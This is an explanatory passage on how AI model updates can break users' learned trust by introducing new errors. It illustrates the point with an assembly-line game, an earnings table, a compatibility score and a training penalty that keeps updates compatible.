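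The researchers tested this in the assembly-line game with the AI called Marvin. Halfway through 150 objects, they raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin failed only on objects it had failed on before, while for others it also made new errors. Players who faced the new errors did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn which objects Marvin failed on.

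This can be costly because the game pays 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and deducts 16 for accepting a wrong one. Suppose a player has learned exactly which 20 of every 100 objects Marvin gets wrong and accepts its answer on the other 80. If the update moves all of Marvin's errors to those 80 objects, the results are as follows.

| Per 100 objects | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
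|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Just after an update with no new errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Just after an update with only new errors | 80 | 15 | $0.20 |
| After learning the new pattern | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

The update reduces Marvin's errors by a quarter, but the player's earnings fall by 94% until they learn the new pattern of errors. Learning it may take a few dozen objects in a game with instant feedback. It would take much longer for a doctor who finds out weeks later whether a patient returned to hospital.

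To measure how much an update disrupts what users have learned, the researchers propose a compatibility score:

*C* = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update adds no new errors. In the example where all the errors move, the score is 65/80, or 0.81. The researchers also trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, then retrained them on more data. The new versions were better overall, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. The old versions had learned from 200 cases and the new ones from 5,000, so a typical update to a mature product may cause less disruption.

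The effect also depends on whether the user already checks the AI's predictions. A doctor who had learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients would be at risk of accepting the new errors, even if she had read the original documentation carefully, while one who had always checked those predictions would not.

Developers can train a new version to avoid new errors. The method adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

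*L*_c = *L* + *λD*

Here *L* is the ordinary penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions, and *D* counts that penalty again for cases the old version got right. A higher *λ* penalizes new errors more heavily. In the researchers' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

When an update unavoidably introduces new errors, users need to know where those errors occur. Pesenti and colleagues found that people seemed to reset their expectations after hearing that an AI had changed. If the announcement gives only a higher accuracy figure, users can't tell which of the things they learned about the old version still apply. A more useful notice would list the weaknesses that the update fixed, those that remain and any new ones, so the doctor would know to start checking the predictions for elderly patients.
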